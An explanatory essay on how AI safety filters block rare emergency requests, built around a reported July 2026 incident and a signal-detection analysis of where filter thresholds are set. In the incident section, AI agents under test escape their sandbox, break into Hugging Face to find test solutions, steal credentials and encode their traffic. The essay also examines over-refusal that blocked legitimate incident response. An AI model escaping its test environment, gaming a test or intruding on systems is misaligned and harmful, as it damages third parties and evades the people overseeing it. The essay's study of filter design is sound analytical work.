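# How AI safety filters treat rare emergencies that look like abuse

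## What a safety filter does, and how it can block an emergency

A safety filter is any automated layer that can stop or weaken an AI system's answer. Companies that sell access to AI models run filters so that the models don't help people break into computers, poison someone or build weapons. A filter works mainly from the text of a request, which doesn't reliably show what the person wants. A malicious script contains the same commands whether the person pasting it in wants to run it or to find out what it has just done to a hospital's servers. Most mistaken refusals waste a few minutes and irritate the user, but a few withhold an answer that someone needs within minutes or hours to prevent serious harm.

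### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attacker got in through a malicious dataset that ran the attacker's code when the company's servers processed it. The attacker then collected credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

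The responders then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions what the attacker had touched and in what order, which credentials it had reached, and which actions were decoys. The company estimated that such work usually takes days, so the team gave it to AI agents. It first tried frontier models, the most capable on the market, which outside providers run on their own servers. The requests had to include real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the attacker used to control its tools, and the providers' filters blocked them. Hugging Face wrote that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters), ran it on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours.

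The disclosure did not name the models that blocked the work. On 24 July, James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, identified them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. Three days later, Hugging Face itself named Claude Opus and Fable in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline says the two models "refused a large part of that work", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The Italian technology firm noze, in its summary *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, adds that the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

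On 16 July Hugging Face did not know what had powered the attacker, and wrongly suspected either a hosted model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an open-weight model without any. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the attacker was a group of its own models. While taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, they had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

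The attacker had no working filter because its developer had removed it for a test, while the defenders faced one at full strength. These facts do not support a case against filters. Stricter or looser filters on public products would have made no difference to this attack, and OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. Hugging Face wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and advised other defenders to have a local model vetted and ready before an incident.

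#### What the delay cost

Nobody has published a figure for the delay. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, says in its essay *The safety penalty* (2026) that changing models delayed the response, but neither the essay nor Hugging Face's disclosure says by how much. The essay is also advocacy, arguing that security teams should control the safeguards on the models they use.

By noze's account, the attacker's first action came on 9 July at 02:28 UTC and its last on 13 July at 14:14, after the security team had cut network access. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places the work with GLM-5.2 after that containment. If this is right, the delay from the refusals gave the attacker no extra time inside. Failures in Hugging Face's own monitoring better explain why the attacker had four and a half days. Several tools raised alerts during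 the attack, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody connected them.

A slow analysis can still do damage after containment, though, because a stolen credential works until somebody revokes it. The attacker had encoded much of its traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets in it. Decoding the traffic, which the team did with GLM-5.2, recovered four times as many. Until they had a model that would decode the traffic, the responders could see perhaps a quarter of what they had to revoke. The attacker was also still running elsewhere. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to replace further credentials its investigation had found. However, Hugging Face had begun replacing secrets as a precaution, beyond those it knew the attacker had taken, and OpenAI dates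 the compromise of its systems to 11–13 July, which suggests that the agents did not get back in. The delay probably took up some hours of skilled work at a bad moment and left a period of exposure that, as far as anyone has reported, did no further harm.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed because its business involves running open-weight models. Cisco Talos doubts that most organisations could have made the same switch on short notice. The substitute, GLM-5.2, was also strong. The Beijing company Z.ai had released it only in mid-June, and Fortune (2026) relays reports that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A town council with the same logs but no machines to run such a model would have had to go back to reading the logs by hand.

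### The layers of a filter

Providers usually stack several mechanisms, and a request can fail at any of them.

An **input check** runs before the main model starts on an answer. A separate and usually smaller model, called a classifier, scores how harmful the request looks, and the system blocks the request if the score is above a set threshold. The classifier typically scores all the text it receives, including earlier messages and pasted material. This is bad for incident responders, who may paste in a thousand lines of attack commands with one line explaining that they come from an investigation. Nearly all of that text raises the score, and the one line that might lower it is something any attacker could also type.

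Many systems also **check the answer during generation**, because an innocent-looking question can lead to a harmful answer. They update a score as the model writes and cut the answer off if the score crosses the threshold. Some emergency requests will pass the input check and fail this one. For example, suppose a responder asks the model to decode a block of scrambled characters. The request contains nothing recognisable as an attack, but if the model decodes the block correctly, the answer is readable, working malware.

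**The model's own refusal.** Training also teaches the main model to decline certain requests. The model does this while writing the answer, at the same time as the check just described, but there is no separate score for an engineer to inspect and no threshold to move. The tendency to refuse is spread through the model's parameters, so to change it the provider has to retrain the model or alter its standing instructions. OpenAI's description of its test that went wrong treats the two kinds of safeguard separately. The models had "reduced cyber refusals", which is a property of the model, and they ran without the production classifiers, which are separate systems. It is less clear which kind stopped Hugging Face. In July's disclosure the company wrote that guardrails "blocked" its requests, and in the later timeline it wrote that models "refused", but either word could describe either mechanism.

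Instead of refusing a flagged request, a system can pass it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5. According to its announcement, quoted in the Interconnects newsletter essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, requests that the classifiers connect with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers) go automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. That figure covers all users and doesn't measure how often legitimate security requests trigger the switch. The essay called the filters "quite sensitive", based on examples that users were posting. A fallback also helps only if the second model will do the work. Hugging Face met refusals from both Fable and Opus, so switching between them would probably have helped it little.

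**Account action.** The last layer applies to the user rather than to a single request. A provider can tally an account's flagged requests and then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, described such a crackdown in November on people who used AI coding tools to reverse-engineer their own devices. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who had been studying Samsung smart televisions. The first reports of bans date from 12 October. Two weeks later an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. OpenAI permits reverse engineering with Codex, and Anthropic publishes a list of permitted cyber uses, so the written rules did not cause these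 blocks.

Account action is potentially the most harmful layer for someone in an emergency, because closing an account blocks every later answer, including those that no classifier would have flagged, while blocking a request withholds only one. A responder who submits thousands of attack commands through one account in an afternoon produces the kind of record that such a system is designed to detect.

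### Failing without learning why

When users can see a refusal, they at least know to look elsewhere. Hugging Face could change models because it knew that the first ones had not done the work. The layers differ a good deal in how visible their refusals are to the user.

Anthropic tells the user whenever fallback happens on Fable 5. An input check may produce a clear notice, but software that calls a model automatically may receive only a generic error. An answer that a classifier cuts off halfway can look like a lost connection. The model's own refusal is usually clear, but its stated reason is less reliable than it looks, because the explanation is more text from the same model, not a record of what caused the refusal. A model can also answer in part and leave out the sensitive portion without saying so. When a provider acts against an account, the user may get a label such as "cyber abuse"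 without knowing which of several hundred requests led to it.

Some safeguards weaken a model's answers without telling the user. The online essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's announcement of one for requests about building frontier language models. Fable 5 still answers these requests, with no notice and no fallback, but the safeguard makes the answers less effective. The methods include changing the prompt before the model processes it, adding a "steering vector" that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and adjusting a small set of its parameters. Anthropic's aim is to hinder competitors who break the terms of service, and it explicitly contrasts this safeguard with those for cybersecurity and biology, which users can see. The announcement is therefore not evidence that anyone treats emergencies this way, though it shows that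 a provider could. During a breach, a secretly weakened answer would be worse than a refusal, because a responder given an incomplete list of stolen credentials would revoke only those and believe the job was finished.

### The four outcomes of a decision

Leaving partial measures aside, a filter either stops a request or lets it through, and the request is either legitimate or harmful.

| | The filter stops it | The filter lets it through |
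|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate request** | False block | Correct pass |
| **Harmful request** | Correct block | Missed abuse |

"False alarm" and "miss" are more common names for the two errors, but they mean different things in research on spam, medical alarms and AI. The terms "false block" and "missed abuse" avoid that confusion.

The refusals that Hugging Face met were false blocks. The attack on it doesn't count as missed abuse in the table, because OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that would have made the decision. The incident is therefore useful for studying false blocks but nearly useless for estimating missed abuse. Fallback and silent weakening can belong in either column, depending on the result. If the weaker model decodes the malware, the request has in effect passed. If it can't, the user is no better off than after a refusal, even though the provider's records show an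 answer.

### What makes a request an emergency request

An emergency request is a legitimate request where help within minutes or hours prevents serious harm. Those that filters handle poorly share three features.

Emergencies that look like abuse are rare. On a given day, few organisations are in the middle of a breach, and few parents are standing over an open pill bottle. Developers therefore have few real examples for training or testing a filter.

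These emergencies are also too urgent for most of the usual ways to correct a false block. A user can appeal a decision, write to customer support or apply for trusted access, a programme that loosens filters for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, but all of these take time. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme and announced this on 21 July, eight days after the attacker's last recorded action on Hugging Face's systems.

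Finally, they contain the same material as an attack, and the user cannot avoid this by choosing milder words. If responders strip the attack commands from a log before submitting it, they remove the evidence they want the model to examine.

A hospital technician might find an unfamiliar script running at three in the morning on a server that holds patient records, paste it into an AI system, and ask what it does, which passwords it collects and which other machines it can reach. A criminal who had bought the same script and wanted to know what it could do would send the same file and ask much the same question. Similarly, a parent who finds a two-year-old beside an open bottle of iron tablets might count how many are missing and ask how many would kill a 12-kilogram child, which is also what someone planning to poison a child would ask.

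The problem changes if one of the features is missing. The Codex user with the Samsung television was wrongly blocked, which was annoying but not urgent. A question about how to resuscitate a drowned child is as urgent as a request can be, but a filter has little reason to block it because it contains nothing an attacker would want. The Hugging Face analysis was clearly rare, and its content clearly looked like abuse. It was also urgent because the stolen credentials might still have worked, though the case for urgency would be stronger if the attacker had still been inside.

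The harm from a false block also depends on what other help is available. The parent can call a poison centre or an ambulance, and should do so whatever the AI system answers, so a refusal that includes the phone number still provides much of the help a full answer would. The technician, however, may have nobody to call at that hour.

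## How costs and probabilities set the threshold

The hospital technician and the criminal with the same script send a filter nearly the same text, so it gives both requests nearly the same score. Whether the technician gets an answer depends on where the provider has set the threshold. Signal detection theory is the standard way to choose that threshold. The theory began in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group (Acoustics Today, 2021). Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who must decide whether a varying voltage is noise alone or noise plus a signal. David Green and John Swets extended the idea to how people detect faint sounds and sights, and published the result as a book in 1966. The theory applies to any yes-or-no decision based on unreliable evidence, such as whether a suitcase contains a weapon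 or a mammogram shows cancer (Landy, *Signal Detection Theory*).

### Overlapping scores

Harmless requests get different scores because some mention poisons or passwords and most don't. A plot of many harmless requests by score has a hump, with most near the middle and a few far out on either side. Abusive requests form a second hump at higher scores. The humps overlap because some harmless requests look more like abuse than some abusive ones do.

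The standard version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal curves (bell curves) of the same width. Scores are in units of that width, the standard deviation, with zero at the average ordinary request. The distance between the centres of the two curves is called d' ("d-prime"). A filter with a d' of 0 can't tell abuse from ordinary requests, and the curves overlap less as d' increases. Most of the examples below use a d' of 3, so abuse averages 3.

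The threshold is a vertical line in this picture, and the filter blocks everything to the right of it. The part of the ordinary curve to the right of the line is the share of ordinary requests that the filter falsely blocks, and the part of the abuse curve to the left is the share of abuse that it misses. Moving the line right reduces false blocks but increases missed abuse. As long as the curves overlap, no position eliminates both errors.

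Peterson and colleagues plotted these trade-offs on a graph they called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. For each possible threshold, it shows the share of abuse the filter stops against the share of legitimate requests it stops. With a d' of 3, a filter that blocks 0.1% of ordinary requests catches 46% of abuse. If it blocks 1% it catches 75%, and if it blocks 5% it catches 91%. The provider can choose any point on this curve by moving the threshold, but needs a better filter to catch more abuse without blocking more ordinary requests. With a d' of 4, blocking 1% of ordinary requests would catch 95% of abuse.

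### Moving the threshold and improving the filter

A change in one error rate doesn't show whether a filter has become better at telling requests apart or is just more likely to block them. Suppose a provider announces that its filter now catches 91% of abuse, up from 75%. If false blocks have also risen from 1% to 5%, d' is still 3, and the filter is only more likely to block. Calculating d' requires both rates. Each is converted to a z-score (its position on a standard normal curve), and the score for false blocks is subtracted from the score for caught abuse.

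Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this for the refusals of 13 language models. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Some prompts stressed refusing harmful requests, others stressed answering directly, and six other types had different priorities. The prompts mostly moved the threshold. Prompt type accounted for 29% of the variation in willingness to refuse that other factors didn't explain, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d'. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts. For a model with a d' of 2.4, roughly the study's average, the average threshold shift from "answer" to "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74%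 to 82%, and of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

More precise instructions didn't help the models discriminate either. When the prompt spelled out its conditions and said what to do in doubtful cases, the models refused more, but their average d' barely changed (2.36 with vague prompts, 2.41 with the most detailed). A developer who adds "if unsure, refuse" should therefore expect more false blocks and less missed abuse. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Another language model classified the responses, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with it on only 69%. The study also tested its three strongest models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

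Newer models don't always have a higher d'. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents stop when they should and go ahead when they should. d' rose from 1.37 for GPT-5.4 to 1.78 for GPT-5.5, so the newer model was better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d' hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), though the newer one was clearly more likely to act. A user who noticed only fewer refusals could have thought both newer models had improved in the same way.

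### The cost-weighted rule

To pick a point on the curve, the provider has to decide how bad each error is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Here, p is the probability that a given request is abuse, C_FB is the cost of a false block, C_MA is the cost of missed abuse, and correct decisions have zero cost.

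If the filter blocks the request, it makes a mistake only when the request is legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FB. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is p × C_MA. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_MA > (1 − p) × C_FB

which rearranges to

p > C_FB / (C_FB + C_MA).

If missed abuse and a false block cost the same, the filter should block any request that is more likely than not to be abuse. If missed abuse costs 100 times as much, the cut-off falls to 1/101, or about 1%. About 99 of every 100 requests exactly at that cut-off are legitimate, but blocking them is still correct. They are part of the filter's safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones pass. Banks make the same calculation, and Elkan points out that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even when it is most likely genuine.

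The cost of a false block and the cost of missed abuse are both differences between blocking a request and letting it through. Petrides and Verbeke (2020) make this explicit in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* by subtracting the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the mistake. The cost of falsely blocking the parent with the iron tablets is therefore only the extra harm caused by the lack of an answer, not all the harm from the poisoning. Similarly, the cost of missed abuse is low if the attacker could have got the same answer from an open-weight model a minute later. This is easy to get wrong, and Elkan found an example in a published set of German loan data. Its cost table includes a cost for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank has the same cash in both cases.

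#### From probabilities to scores

The rule above needs the probability of abuse, while the filter has only a score. Bayes' rule connects them. The odds that a request is abuse equal the odds before anyone looked at it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is for an abusive request than for a legitimate one. Put in these terms, the filter should block when

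likelihood ratio > β, where β = (odds of benign to abuse) × (C_FB / C_MA).

So β is the strength of evidence needed before blocking. Rare abuse raises it and costly abuse lowers it.

Blocking exactly the inputs whose likelihood ratio is above β gives the lowest expected cost that any filter can achieve with the same evidence. *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (Tanner, 1961) gives a short proof, due to Fox. Minimising the expected cost means maximising the share of abuse stopped minus β times the share of legitimate requests stopped. Blocking an input adds to that total the probability of seeing it from abuse, minus β times the probability of seeing it from a legitimate user. The total is largest if the filter blocks every input that adds a positive amount and no others, and the amount is positive exactly when the likelihood ratio is above β.

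For two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at score x is exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the threshold on the score itself:

threshold = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'.

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second term moves the line right when β is above 1 and left when β is below 1.

Real scores don't fit these curves so neatly. Landy notes that if the two curves have different widths, they cross twice, and the best rule then has two cut-offs instead of one. Abusive requests also don't all cluster around one score. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter called Jev, found that the harmful requests in one benchmark, XSTest, got lower scores on average than those in another, AdvBench, so the number of harmful XSTest requests that got through depended much more on the threshold. A developer with enough labelled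 requests can skip the formula, compute the total cost at every candidate threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, as Petrides and Verbeke describe. The formula is still the easiest way to see how much each quantity matters.

### A worked example

Suppose scores for ordinary requests are centred on 0 and scores for abusive requests on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. There are 999 ordinary requests for each abusive one, and missing an abusive request is 100 times as bad as blocking an ordinary one. Then β = 999 × 1/100 = 9.99, and the threshold is 1.5 + ln(9.99)/3, or about 2.27. At this threshold, the filter blocks 77% of abusive requests and 1.2% of ordinary ones.

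Starting from the midpoint of 1.5, the rarity of abuse (odds of 999 to 1 against) raises the threshold by 2.30, and its hundredfold cost lowers it by 1.54. Landy says baggage screeners and radiologists face the same conflict, because bombs and tumours are rare but terrible to miss. In experiments, people usually adjust their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, which is a reason to calculate it instead of setting it by feel.

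Suppose the scores for emergencies centre on 2.5, close to abuse, with the same spread, because emergencies contain much of the same material as attacks. With the threshold at 2.27, the filter blocks 59% of them. The filter is working as designed, and someone who looked only at its 1.2% false-block rate for ordinary requests would not suspect a problem.

If a false block is instead given the same cost as missed abuse, β is 999 and the threshold rises to about 3.80. The filter then blocks about 10% of emergencies and almost no ordinary requests (0.007%), but it stops only 21% of abuse. The filter separates ordinary requests from abuse equally well in both cases (d' = 3), and only the stated costs have changed.

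Developers often choose a threshold without stating any costs, but the choice still implies some. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, uses the Youden index to set what it calls the optimal threshold for several filters. This method picks the threshold that maximises the share of abuse stopped minus the share of legitimate requests stopped, which is the case β = 1 in Fox's formula. At odds of 999 to 1, that threshold is the best choice only if missed abuse costs 999 times as much as a false block. In the worked example, the method would put the threshold at 1.5 and block 84% of emergencies.

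The common cut-off of 0.5 can have the same effect. If a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, its output is at best the probability of abuse in that mixture. Elkan gives the formula for converting it to the probability in real traffic, assuming that each kind of request looks the same there as in the training data. If real traffic contains 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, an output of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.1%, and even an output of 0.9 becomes only 0.9%, slightly too low to justify blocking in the worked example.

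### One average cost for every false block

The calculation of the 2.27 threshold treated all false blocks as equally bad. Using their average cost instead barely changes the result. Suppose that one legitimate request in 100,000 is an emergency, and that blocking it has a cost of 100, the same as missing abuse, while blocking any other legitimate request has a cost of 1. The average cost over all legitimate requests is then 1.001, so the threshold moves by less than a thousandth of a point and the filter still blocks 59% of emergencies.

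Averaging over all traffic is also a mathematical mistake, because emergencies aren't spread evenly over the scores. At a score of 2.27, the ratio of emergencies to ordinary requests is nearly 13 times what it is in traffic as a whole. The threshold should depend on the harm caused by blocking requests that score near it.

Averaging the cost of a mistaken block over all legitimate requests does no harm when a blocked emergency costs 100, but it does when the cost is much higher, such as 10,000, or 100 times the cost of missed abuse. That ratio is plausible because most abusive requests probably lead to nothing, while a blocked emergency could end in a death. The average cost is then 1.1, which suggests a threshold of 2.30. The correct method, which weights each kind of request by how common it is at each score, gives about 2.99. Moving from the averaged threshold to the correct one reduces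 the share of emergencies blocked from 58% to 31%, but it also lowers the share of abuse stopped to 50%.

A correctly calculated threshold may still block many emergencies. With the cost back at 100, a threshold of 2.27 gives a total cost of about 35.5 per thousand requests, of which blocked emergencies contribute only 0.6. Raising the threshold to 3.80 would remove most of that 0.6 but more than double the total, because much more abuse would get through. If a provider uses a single threshold, raising it to let emergencies through also lets through more abuse across all its traffic.

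A better method, from fraud detection, is to give each case its own threshold. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives the example of a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs the bank €100 on average and stopping it costs €10 in administration, so the bank should stop it. At that administrative cost, the bank should stop a €1,000 transfer whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%, but a €50 transfer only when it is above 20%. Petrides and Verbeke state the general rule that each case needs a separate threshold whenever costs differ from case to case.

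By the same logic, a filter should require much stronger evidence before it blocks a possible emergency. A bank can read the amount off the transfer, but a request to an AI system has no field that reliably shows how much harm a false block would do. The filter would have to infer from other evidence that the request was an emergency. The score is nearly useless for that, because the average scores for emergencies and abuse are only half a standard deviation apart in the example. A random abusive request scores higher than a random ordinary one 98% of the time, but higher than a random emergency only 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even a score as high as 5 is only about three times as probable from abuse as from an emergency.

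A filter can get better at separating abuse from ordinary requests and still block more emergencies. If a developer raised d' between ordinary requests and abuse from 3 to 4, the ROC curve would look much better. But if the average score for emergencies also rose, to 3.5, the recalculated threshold would be about 2.58 and the filter would block 82% of emergencies, up from 59%. Emergencies benefit from changes that separate them from abuse, even if those changes do nothing for the other 99.999% of legitimate requests.

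### Fixing one error rate instead

All of this assumes that somebody can put a number on how bad each error is. Many people would refuse to say how many irritated programmers are as bad as one poisoned child. The Neyman-Pearson approach, which two statisticians developed for testing hypotheses in the 1920s and 1930s, doesn't require that comparison. One picks the error that matters more, sets a limit on how often it may happen, and then makes the other error as rare as possible within that limit. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that by long convention the limit in statistical tests is usually 5%.

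Peterson and colleagues showed that the best observer under the Neyman-Pearson approach uses the likelihood ratio, as the best observer does when minimising costs, so both approaches pick a point on the same ROC curve. Any limit on an error rate therefore corresponds to some ratio of costs, even if nobody has considered that ratio. The table shows several rules applied to the worked example, with a d' of 3 and odds of 999 to 1. The last column gives the cost of missed abuse that would lead to the same threshold, with a false block counted as 1.

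| Rule | Threshold | Ordinary requests blocked | Emergencies blocked | Abuse stopped | Implied cost of missed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed abuse costs 100 times a false block | 2.27 | 1.2% | 59% | 77% | 100 |
| Equal costs | 3.80 | 0.007% | 10% | 21% | 1 |
| Block at most 1% of ordinary requests | 2.33 | 1% | 57% | 75% | 84 |
| Miss at most 5% of abuse | 1.36 | 8.8% | 87% | 95% | about 1,540 |
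| Block at most 10% of emergencies | 3.78 | 0.008% | 10% | 22% | 1.1 |

A limit on false blocks among ordinary requests does little for emergencies. A provider could block no more than 1% of ordinary requests and still turn away 57% of people in an emergency. Like the average cost, this measure depends almost entirely on the common case. A limit on missed abuse is worse for emergencies, because the filter has to block even low-scoring abuse, and emergencies have similar scores. *Beyond Red-Teaming* includes the extreme version, a "pessimistic" threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter misses none of them. With 100 examples drawn from the abuse curve here, that threshold would typically be near 0.5, and the filter would block about 98% of emergencies.

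Only a limit on the share of emergencies blocked protects them. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) extends the approach to more than two classes, so a developer could in principle set separate limits for ordinary requests, emergencies and abuse. Sometimes no filter can meet all the limits. In the example, blocking at most 10% of emergencies requires a threshold of at least 3.78, while stopping half of all abuse requires one no higher than 3. The provider then has to relax a limit or find evidence beyond the score. This conflict is useful to know about before launch, but a calculation based on average cost would not reveal it.

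A filter will often exceed a 5% limit on new requests if its threshold is set in the obvious way, so that it blocks 5% of a sample of legitimate requests. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method with 1,000 data sets and found that the true error rate exceeded the limit about half the time. This happens because a sample is as likely to be slightly easier to classify than legitimate requests in general as it is to be slightly harder, and an easier sample leads to a threshold that blocks too many new requests.

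Their remedy is to leave some room. The developer sets aside legitimate requests that played no part in training, sorts them by score, and places the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If there are n requests and the limit is α, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the limit is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests from n. The developer takes the smallest k for which this probability is acceptably low, say 5%. This works with any scoring method and doesn't assume normal curves.

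The formula also gives the number of examples a guarantee needs. The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score in the sample. With n examples, the probability of blocking more than a fraction α of emergencies is then (1 − α)^n. To be 95% sure of blocking no more than 10% of emergencies, a developer needs at least 29 real emergency requests. A 5% limit needs 59, and a 1% limit needs 299. These requests must resemble later emergencies and be independent of each other, so a hundred reports from a single breach don't count as a hundred examples.

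A developer may also not know the costs, but a rough range is often enough. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) builds on decision curve analysis, a method from medical research, and recommends judging a classifier by its consequences over a range of thresholds when the right one is uncertain. In the worked example, if missed abuse costs 50 to 200 times as much as a false block, the best threshold is between about 2.0 and 2.5, and the filter blocks between half and two-thirds of emergencies. Within that range, knowing the cost more exactly would make little difference to someone in an emergency.

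## Why rarity hides the problem

In the worked example, the filter blocked 59% of emergencies and 1.2% of ordinary requests. A provider could run such a filter for years without noticing the problem. To see why, we can convert those percentages into counts for a million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive and 10 are emergencies, with the threshold still at 2.27.

| Kind of request | Number | Stopped | Let through |
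|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 998,990 | about 11,700 | about 987,300 |
| Emergency | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Abusive | 1,000 | 768 | 232 |

The filter stops roughly 12,500 requests, of which 768 are abuse. Its precision, the share of stopped requests that are abuse, is therefore about 6%. It stops about 15 legitimate requests for each abusive one.

The filter wrongly blocks 1.17% of the 999,000 legitimate requests overall. That rate would still be 1.17% if it blocked none of the ten emergencies or all of them, because ten requests change the rate by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Chance has a bigger effect, since two batches of a million requests from the same users would typically differ by about a hundred blocked ordinary requests. A provider could retrain its filter and truthfully report 1% fewer false blocks, even if the filter now blocked all ten emergencies instead of six.

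More data doesn't help, because even though the average over a billion requests is more exact, emergencies still make up only one part in 100,000 of it. Only a separate figure for emergencies can show the failure, and calculating one requires knowing which requests were emergencies. Reading through the false blocks is a slow way to find out, since only about one in 2,000 is an emergency and a reviewer who read 500 at random would probably find none. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse the false positives of intrusion detectors as deeply as the true ones. The same advice applies to AI filters, since a count of false blocks doesn't show who made the blocked requests.

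A crude filter can flag some kinds of harmless conversation far more often than others. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) includes a score called SurfaceRisk, which rates conversations by their wording. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 24.8% of one set of harmless conversations, but 84.4% of another set that shared much of its vocabulary with real attacks. If the second kind made up one in 100,000 harmless conversations, the overall rate would still round to 24.8%. SurfaceRisk is far cruder than a modern classifier, so the 84.4% doesn't indicate how commercial filters perform.

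Averages can also hide a failure to catch abuse. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested the same safety classifiers in two ways, either reasoning step by step before judging a text or answering directly. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the reasoning versions. But at the strict settings that real products need, often with fewer than 1% of harmless texts flagged, those versions caught less of the harmful material.

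### Base rates in psychological testing and intrusion detection

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI filters existed. In the 1950s, clinicians used cut-off scores on questionnaires to help decide on diagnosis and treatment. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If 95% of a clinic's patients don't have a condition, a clinician who never diagnoses it is right 95% of the time, so relying on a test that is right 90% of the time leads to more mistakes. Meehl and Rosen found that most published tests were difficult or impossible to judge by this standard.

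The filter in the example makes the right decision on 98.8% of requests. With no filter, 99.9% of decisions would be right, because only one request in 1,000 is abusive. The filter is still worth running, because these percentages weight all mistakes equally and some mistakes do more harm than others. If missing a case of abuse or blocking an emergency does 100 times as much harm as any other false block, the mistakes in a million requests do as much harm as 100,000 ordinary false blocks without the filter and about 35,500 with it.

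*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the argument to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. A fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small site whose computers write a million log entries a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. Grouped in tens, the entries make 100,000 events, two of them intrusions.

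Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, which is about one a day. If it catches both intrusions, two alarms in three are genuine, a precision of 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, precision drops to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognises intrusions. In the published results he reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for his imagined site, though a few came close to what it needed.

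The AI filter in the example has a milder form of the same problem, because abuse there is 50 times as common as intrusions are at Axelsson's site. Its false-block rate would have to fall from 1.17% to 0.077% for half of its blocks to be correct while it still stopped 77% of abuse.

Axelsson's alarm alerts a security officer, who can dismiss a false alarm but will soon stop checking if nearly every alarm is false. An AI filter usually acts on its own, so its mistakes harm the user. A precision of 6% follows from the decision to treat missed abuse as 100 times as bad as a false block, so it doesn't prove that somebody set the filter badly.

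Because attackers are rare, a block is poor evidence against the person who sent the request. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that hackers are such a small share of users that even a good detector's alarm may not make it likely that the user is a hacker. Acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. A provider can sensibly wait for more flags before closing an account if the flags are independent, but an incident responder's flags are not, because a single attack log can produce hundreds of them.

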